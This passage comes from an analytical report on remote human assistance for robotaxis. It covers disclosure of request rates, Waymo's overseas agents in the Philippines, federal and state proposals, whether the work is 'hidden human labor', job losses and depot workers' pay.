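Waymo told Markey that publishing its request rates would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. This is plausible for detailed figures, since a rival that knew the rate for each city and hour could see where Waymo's software performed poorly and estimate the company's labor costs. A single national average, published once a year, would reveal much less.

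Waymo also claimed confidentiality for its operator-to-vehicle ratios, although the same letter gave the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet. Waymo may have meant ratios for particular cities or types of request. Nuro's security concern is reasonable for descriptions of its network, but it is hard to see how an attacker would use an average number of answers per mile.

Companies could instead report to a regulator in confidence. Aurora offered Markey's staff a briefing that would protect its proprietary information, Tesla offered to discuss alternatives through "the appropriate channels", and Waymo objected to sharing the data in a letter without legal protection. NHTSA had already required Zoox to report human inputs monthly. If every company filed similar reports, the agency could ask why a rate had doubled after a software update, or check whether a growing fleet still had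 enough agents.

This would largely answer the objection about trade secrets, but the public still couldn't judge the companies' claims for itself and would have to trust the regulator to notice problems and act on them. The CPUC's experience is discouraging, since it collects useful data but publishes heavily redacted versions.

Partial disclosure seems better than full publication or full secrecy. Companies could send NHTSA monthly request rates by city, and the agency could publish one annual rate per company after a delay. Competitors would still learn something, but probably not enough to outweigh the public's interest in knowing how much these services depend on remote staff.

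### The risk of discouraging requests

Any published rate gives a company a reason to lower it. The company can improve its software, or it can make its cars keep going when they ought to ask. Let *p* be the chance that the car's own plan is wrong, *L* the harm if it acts on a wrong plan, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. If an agent would always catch the mistake, the car should ask when:

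p × L > c

If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a request, the car should request help whenever its chance of error is above 0.1 percent. If bad publicity made each request five times as bad for the company, the company would be tempted to raise that threshold to 0.5 percent. The car would then proceed without help when its chance of error was between 0.1 and 0.5 percent, and would be wrong in up to one in 200 of those cases.

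A fine for each request or a legal limit on the rate would be worse than publication, because it would penalize caution directly. Companies already have some reason to discourage requests, since agents cost money and cars can block streets while they wait for slow answers. Publication would add to this pressure, but less so if the rate counted only answers that the car waited for or that changed its plan. A car could then ask for confirmation while it kept driving without raising the company's rate. Publishing crashes and traffic violations next to the rate would also make it harder for a company to look good by having its cars ask too little.

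### The agents in the Philippines

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. Markey wants all remote assistance for American vehicles to take place in the United States. He objects to overseas assistance on grounds of latency, security, privacy and agents' knowledge of the road.

Waymo responded that distance matters much less for latency than the route a signal takes through the network. Its American centers are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office pointed out that the overseas figure is still two-thirds higher. Distance probably explains a good part of the gap. Light takes about 56 milliseconds to travel 7,000 miles of optical fiber, roughly the distance from San Francisco to Manila. But even with 100 milliseconds added in each direction, an answer from the Philippines arrives only a fifth of a second later, which hardly matters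 if the agent spent several seconds studying the scene.

The security argument is stronger, although Markey overstated it. He warned that hostile actors who physically seized an overseas center could gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles and use them as weapons. But Waymo's agents can't steer the cars, and they respond to requests instead of choosing which cars to contact. The company also encrypts the connection, restricts access to its buildings and requires a hardware-based login.

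An intruder who took control of a center could still do damage without steering the cars, by sending wrong answers to every car that requested help. The Austin school bus case showed that a car may act on a wrong answer. Moving work to another center protects the fleet when a center stops responding, but not when it keeps sending bad advice that looks genuine. A center in Arizona could suffer the same attack, but American police and courts would have clearer authority over the building and its staff. Waymo's audit covered cybersecurity, but the company did not tell Markey which country the auditors visited.

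Video from the cars can show passengers and passers-by, so privacy raises a similar question of jurisdiction. Motional's agents can't see or hear anything inside the cabin. May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data streamed to its agents after a session ends. Waymo described its encryption and access controls but gave no comparable assurance.

Markey's office argued that a foreign license can't substitute for an American one because the rules of the road differ. Those rules also differ among American states, and an agent licensed in Michigan may answer a request from a car in Texas. Waymo's training in local road rules and its certification tests are more relevant to the job than a general driving test. The office accepted Motional's exception for agents whose disabilities prevent them from getting a license, which makes sense if the concern is whether agents know the rules.

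Interiano explained that a license also lets a company check an applicant's driving record and reject people with serious offenses. Waymo requires clean records in the Philippines too, though an American regulator may find those harder to verify.

The Austin case doesn't support Markey's argument about overseas staff, because the agent was in Michigan. Four weeks after the NTSB published the agent's location, Markey's office still asked whether the agent had held an American license and whether high latency had played a part. Error rates for each center would be much better evidence, but Waymo has not published any. Without them, there is little evidence that Philippine agents give worse advice, and the best reason to require domestic centers is legal control over a security risk.

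### Proposals in Washington

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on March 31 that he had asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use remote agents. He also promised a bill that would set standards for latency and for agents' location and qualifications, and include "robust reporting requirements". He appears not to have introduced it by early December 2026.

NHTSA has concentrated on how the cars behave. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans for safety requirements based on "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. The agency hoped to finish before President Trump's term ended. Morrison also pressed companies to stop their cars from interfering with first responders, a problem that can get worse when remote staff are slow to respond.

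Representative Kevin Mullin proposed national standards on the same problem in July (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). His AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would standardize what companies do when their cars meet emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, 2026).

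The BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee approved 62 to 2 in May, has the most detailed rules for remote staff of any federal proposal, but they apply to trucks and other commercial vehicles. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes a provision requiring "all remote assistants, driverless operations dispatchers, and remote drivers" to be in the United States or its territories. Aurora already meets that requirement, and Bot Auto, another driverless truck company, announced in August that its remote assistants would be in the United States (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*).

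The bill would also set up a committee to recommend how many vehicles one person may be responsible for. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the bill's provisions on remote staff cover remote drivers and remote assistants who perform parts of the dynamic driving task. Under J3016, remote assistants perform none of that task, so it is unclear whether a limit would apply to people who only give advice.

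Congress had not settled the bill by mid-November. Campaigners were petitioning Democrats to abandon it (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*), but Rick Larsen, the Democrat due to take over the House transportation committee, still supported it (Aued, 2026, *Thursday's Headlines Take On the Status Quo*).

For passenger cars, the main House proposal is the SELF DRIVE Act. Its substitute text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026), would require a safety case, a national repository of crash data and quarterly mileage reports. The mileage reports would provide the denominator for a rate of requests per mile, but the repository's listed contents do not include remote assistance requests.

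Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February, after Debbie Dingell, a Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support. The bill would also limit state and local authority over self-driving cars, which could prevent states from filling the gaps. Peters and colleagues wrote in June that the committee still had no bipartisan agreement on the bill.

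### Proposals in the states and Washington, DC

Florida already required remote operators to be in the United States and hold a driver's license when Markey wrote his letters. In California, State Senator Dave Cortese proposed rules for remote assistants and local technicians who deal with incidents, with civil penalties for violations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed the bill in *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), prepared for a hearing in April.

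The District of Columbia may go further. In November, Councilmember Charles Allen revised a bill so that it would let the city's taxi regulator limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold driver's licenses and set the ratio of operators to vehicles. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that the bill would also cap each company's fleet at 200 vehicles.

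Service could differ between fleets even with a fixed ratio of agents to cars. Suppose each car sends two requests an hour, each request takes an agent 30 seconds, and the regulator requires one agent for every 40 cars. By the Erlang C formula, about 4 percent of requests would have to wait in a fleet of 1,000 cars with 25 agents, compared with about 33 percent in a fleet of 200 cars with five agents. A limit on waiting times would address this more directly, and the regulator would need data on requests and answers to enforce it.

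## Is this hidden human labor?

After Waymo's safety chief told the Senate in February 2026 that some of its remote agents work in the Philippines, TechSpot wrote that the full autonomy of such systems was a myth and that AI relied on human labor, often low-paid, more than people realized.

The complaint about hidden human labor combines three claims: that people secretly drive the cars, that the service depends on people whom customers never see, and that the cars merely move work from drivers to others. Remote controls for steering and braking, or nearly one agent for each moving car, would be evidence of secret driving. Researchers can test dependence by looking at what happens to the service when nobody answers the cars' requests for help. To find out whether work has merely moved, they have to count everyone who supports a ride, both with a driver and without one. Companies often respond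 to the claim of dependence by denying that anyone drives the cars remotely, which addresses only the first claim.

### Whether people secretly drive the cars

The evidence is strongly against the idea that humans secretly drive robotaxis on ordinary trips. Waymo and Cruise had far too few agents on duty to drive more than a small part of their fleets remotely. Auditors also watched Waymo's agents at work. Motional, May Mobility and Aurora told Markey that their staff cannot drive a vehicle remotely, and Nuro said that its staff do not drive remotely. These four companies haven't published enough about their staffing for anyone to check their statements in the same way.

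Tesla and Zoox allow remote driving in limited cases, but neither keeps it secret. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 miles an hour, so its operators are very unlikely to be driving passengers across Austin this way.

One worker's account seems to conflict with Waymo's statement that its agents cannot drive the cars. Bay Area Current's *Cleaning Up Poop* (2026) is an interview with an anonymous contractor at a Waymo depot in San Francisco. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) reports the contractor as saying that only a remote operator in the Philippines or a senior employee with a work phone can take control of a stuck car. The same worker said that nobody can simply take over a moving car with a customer inside. The contractor worked in a garage, not a remote center, and may have used "take control" to mean sending the car instructions. Waymo's statement, which an audit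 supports, is the better evidence of whether agents can drive the cars.

Guillaud also writes that 1.5 workers assisted each Cruise car and stepped in every two to five kilometers. The New York Times had reported the distance in miles, and its figure of 1.5 workers per car probably covered many jobs besides remote assistance. A reader of the French version would think Cruise's cars needed far more remote help than anyone had reported.

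### Amazon's shops without checkouts

The writer Astra Taylor coined the word "fauxtomation" in her essay *The Automation Charade* (2018) for technology that seems automatic because the people doing the work are out of sight. She describes a man collecting a meal who marveled that an app knew his order was ready early, when the woman behind the counter had sent him the message. Taylor objected to the false impression, and also argued that customers who believe a machine did the work will think the worker's labor is worth less.

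Amazon's Just Walk Out is a well-documented comparison for robotaxis. Cameras and shelf sensors track what shoppers pick up, and Amazon charges them after they leave. The Information, a technology news site, reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, while Amazon's internal target was 50. More than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. The figures spread widely in April 2024, when Amazon was removing the technology from its Fresh supermarkets in the United States, and many readers concluded that people in India had been watching shoppers live.

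Amazon disputed both the review rate and that conclusion. It said the workers mainly labeled video to train the software and checked only "a small minority" of visits, using recorded clips. It appears not to have published its own rate.

The dispute over Amazon went much like the one over Cruise. In each case, journalists reported a high figure from inside the company. The company replied that the figure gave the wrong impression of what people did, but didn't say how often a person had changed the outcome. The work differs in timing. A reviewer can correct a grocery bill an hour after the shopper has gone home, so Amazon could have used people for most sales without customers noticing. A passenger is more likely to notice a car waiting for an answer, although many requests don't make the car wait.

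The closest equivalent of Amazon's figure would be the share of rides in which a person answered at least one request. Waymo's cars drive four million miles and give 400,000 rides a week, which is ten miles per ride, including the miles they drive empty. The earlier examples based on Waymo's staffing ranged from one answer every 3.5 miles to one every 113. If answers came at random, between 8 and 94 percent of rides would include at least one. The disputed 70 percent for Amazon's shops falls inside that range. Waymo's staffing therefore isn't enough to tell whether most rides happen without human help.

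The ADS does the driving, so "fauxtomation" is a poor description of it. The term is a somewhat better description of advertising that calls a car "fully autonomous" and doesn't mention the remote center. The companies have publicly acknowledged these centers. Waymo explained its remote assistance in 2024, and Zoox has posted videos of its tacticians' tools. But the companies don't disclose how much work the centers' staff do.

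### Few agents, total dependence in rare cases

The service depends on these people. The San Francisco power cut showed this, as does Zoox's policy of withdrawing cars when its tacticians are too busy. Motional told Markey that its remote staff are not a "failsafe". That is fair in that its cars can stop safely on their own, but they still need people to finish some trips.

This is compatible with a high number of cars per agent, because the ratio depends on how long agents spend helping, not on what would happen if they stopped. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 190 miles a day and need help to get out of a situation once every 500 miles. The fleet then has 380 such cases a day. If each takes an agent two minutes, the total is about 13 hours of work, or about half of one round-the-clock position. If nobody answered, almost a third of the fleet would get stuck during the first day. Sending a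 roadside worker to all 380 cases, at an hour each, would take 380 hours of work.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the work left to people tends to be difficult. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then handle abnormal situations with little recent practice at the ordinary task. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators supervised processes they had once run by hand.

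Remote agents avoid part of this problem, because easy requests give them constant practice with their tools. But better software removes the easy requests first. Suppose agents handle 900 easy requests a day, with one mistake in 1,000, and 100 hard ones, with one mistake in 50. They make 2.9 mistakes a day, an error rate of 0.29 percent. If the software starts handling 800 of the easy requests, the agents make 2.1 mistakes a day, but their error rate rises to about 1 percent. An outsider who saw only the rate might conclude that the agents had become careless.

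A vehicle's operator can rely on outside help and still do the driving. Airline pilots fly their planes with help from dispatchers and air traffic controllers. Interiano similarly compares Aurora's agents to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a whole flight, but that difference makes its agents' role smaller than a dispatcher's.

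The analogy with air traffic control accurately describes who operates the vehicle. It also shows how a fleet can depend on remote staff, since an outage at one control center can ground flights across a region. It works less well for judgment, because a pilot can question an instruction that seems wrong, while a robotaxi often has little basis for detecting a bad one.

### The work around a robotaxi

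Remote assistance is a small part of the labor that supports the cars. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), in *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, compared who does each task in taxis, ride-hailing services such as Uber, and robotaxis. They took 11 robotaxi rides in the summer of 2022, interviewed 13 experts and drew on two earlier studies of taxi and ride-hailing drivers. They left out the work of developing and training the software, but the last two rows of this table include some of it.

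| Work | Ride-hailing car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | ADS |
| Answering the car's requests | None | Remote agent |
| Answering riders' questions | Driver and app | Rider support and app |
| Dealing with a crash or breakdown | Driver | Remote staff and roadside crew |
| Cleaning and charging or refueling | Driver | Depot worker |
| Repair | Mechanic | Mechanic, who also maintains sensors |
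| Mapping and road testing | Little or none | Mapping staff and test drivers |
| Labeling images and video for training | Little or none | Data workers |

Some of the driver's work has no obvious replacement. Drivers help disabled passengers, and one expert told Kaplan and colleagues that very little technology substitutes for "the people helping people part of it".

Other work becomes a separate job. According to Guillaud, the depot contractor described cleaning sensors, downloading data from the cars and checking for software updates. Repairs often meant switching a car off and restarting it after 30 minutes. When returning cars jammed the entrance, company policy was to let the cars clear the jam themselves so that the software could learn. Workers stepped in anyway when the jam became serious, which could involve 50 stuck cars and people on the street shouting at the staff.

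The anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri introduced the term "ghost work" in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. They studied people in the United States and India who did small online tasks, such as labeling images or checking text, for companies that used software to assign and pay for the work. Gray and Suri argued that such jobs persist as AI improves, because each advance creates new tasks that machines can't yet do. Motional's requests shifted in a similar way, from stationary obstacles to other problems.

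Most remote agents are not ghost workers in Gray and Suri's sense. They work shifts, and at Tesla and Aurora they are employees. The term better fits the gig workers sent to close Waymo doors that passengers left open. According to Fortune (2026), these workers could spend up to an hour looking for the car, though Waymo said such cases were "not too common". The term may also fit some people who label driving data. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports low wages and unpaid training time among American data workers, but it covers AI work in general, so it is only indirect evidence about robotaxis.

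### How many jobs disappear

The most detailed estimate comes from Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*. They built cost models of traditional taxi and robotaxi services, using rides, documents and interviews with 27 experts. They found that the number of frontline jobs would fall by 57 to 76 percent if work shifted from taxis to robotaxis. Labor would remain a significant cost, but robotaxis would cost less to operate than taxis.

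So robotaxis would eliminate frontline jobs as well as move some of the work. Of every 100 frontline jobs, between 24 and 43 would remain. If staffing grew in proportion to the number of rides, people would have to take 2.3 to 4.2 times as many rides before robotaxis employed as many frontline workers as taxis had.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that costs are highly sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number is low, but that companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly. This is because each worker's cost is divided among the cars. At $30 an hour, going from five cars per worker to ten saves $3 per car per hour, while going from 40 to 80 saves 38 cents. A company with Waymo's ratio would therefore save little by giving each remote agent more cars, and an overworked agent can hold up many cars.

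Press summaries have mostly reported the study accurately. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, makes clear that the range of job losses is a model estimate, not a record of jobs already lost. George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024) is less precise about pay, saying that "worker wages will also shift higher". The original finding was that the distribution of wages would shift higher, which can happen without anyone getting a raise if low-paid jobs disappear.

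A follow-up study, *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026), describes how the tasks are regrouped. Some tasks spread across several jobs, others combine into one, and some new jobs support the automation. As Salvador points out, the study does not estimate how many people the industry will employ.

Estimates from China need more caution. AutocarMax (2026), in *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业”*, cites a brokerage's figures for Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. The brokerage put labor at 230 yuan a day for a fifth-generation car, or 40 percent of its total cost, and 77 yuan for a sixth-generation car, or 26 percent. The newer car's labor cost is almost exactly a third of the older one's, and AutocarMax says Chinese policy requires at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. The brokerage may have assumed one worker per car for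 the older model and one per three for the newer. If so, the drop reflects that assumption and doesn't measure how much less help the newer cars need.

Burleigh (2026) reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, insists the technology isn't taking human work. A company that never employed ride-hailing drivers can truthfully say it has laid none of them off, but they may still have less work than before. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta blames Waymo for falling pay. The union has an interest in the question, and other things can lower drivers' pay.

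A more reassuring study by Tunay Tunca of the University of Maryland and others found that robotaxis probably don't threaten ride-hailing drivers any time soon, partly because robotaxi companies have to build new cars to expand (WTOP, 2026). That may be true for the country as a whole but little comfort to drivers in a city where Waymo already has a large fleet.

The new depots employ few people. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Waymo's Nashville depot, its largest at the time, was to have only about 70 full-time workers. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (2026) gives about the same number for each Waymo depot, which is probably too high for the others if the largest has 70. It also says that Waymo employs only 70 remote agents, but Waymo gave that number for agents on duty at any one time.

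### Pay and conditions

The best pay evidence is for American depot workers. The San Francisco contractor earned $29 an hour, according to Jalopnik. This is believable because the contractor's employer, Transdev, offers $26 to $30 an hour for similar work in the city in its job advertisement *Site Autonomous Vehicle Care*. That is about $54,000 to $62,000 a year full-time, and the job comes with health insurance and a retirement plan. Transdev's *Self Driving Vehicle Operator* (2025) advertised jobs supporting Waymo's cars in San Francisco from $29 an hour.

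The contractor's complaints were mostly about how the work was organized. Handlers received a week of training and learned only two hours before a shift which depot they would work at. Transdev hired people without interviews, according to *The People Maintaining Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Being Treated Horribly, Insider Claims* (Wilkins, 2026). Neither Transdev nor Waymo commented on the contractor's interview.

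Former Lyft drivers at the Nashville depot were much happier. One told Business Insider that he strongly preferred the job to driving, partly because of its regular hours. Another missed talking to passengers but liked the new work more. Lyft runs that depot and arranged the interviews, as Landymore notes, so it may have picked contented workers. The San Francisco account comes from one anonymous person and appeared in a publication that Guillaud describes as left-wing. The two depots have different operators, so both accounts could be accurate.

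Much less is known about what remote agents earn. Interiano wrote that Aurora's agents are eligible for bonuses, company shares and benefits, and that some used to drive its trucks. None of the seven companies told Markey what wage it pays its agents. Waymo told him that a wellness program checks its agents for cognitive overload and that tired agents can log out for a break. It did not say whether those breaks are paid.

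The evidence is thinnest for the Philippines, where outside vendors help to run Waymo's centers. There appears to be no reliable public figure for the agents' pay, and no published account of the work by an agent. *When Waymo Stalls Who You Gonna Call?* (2026) reports that Waymo declined an interview about the agents and sent material it had already published. Lower wages would be an obvious reason to put half the agents there, but Waymo says that a mix of local and international staff supports service around the clock. That is plausible too, since the American night is daytime in the Philippines.
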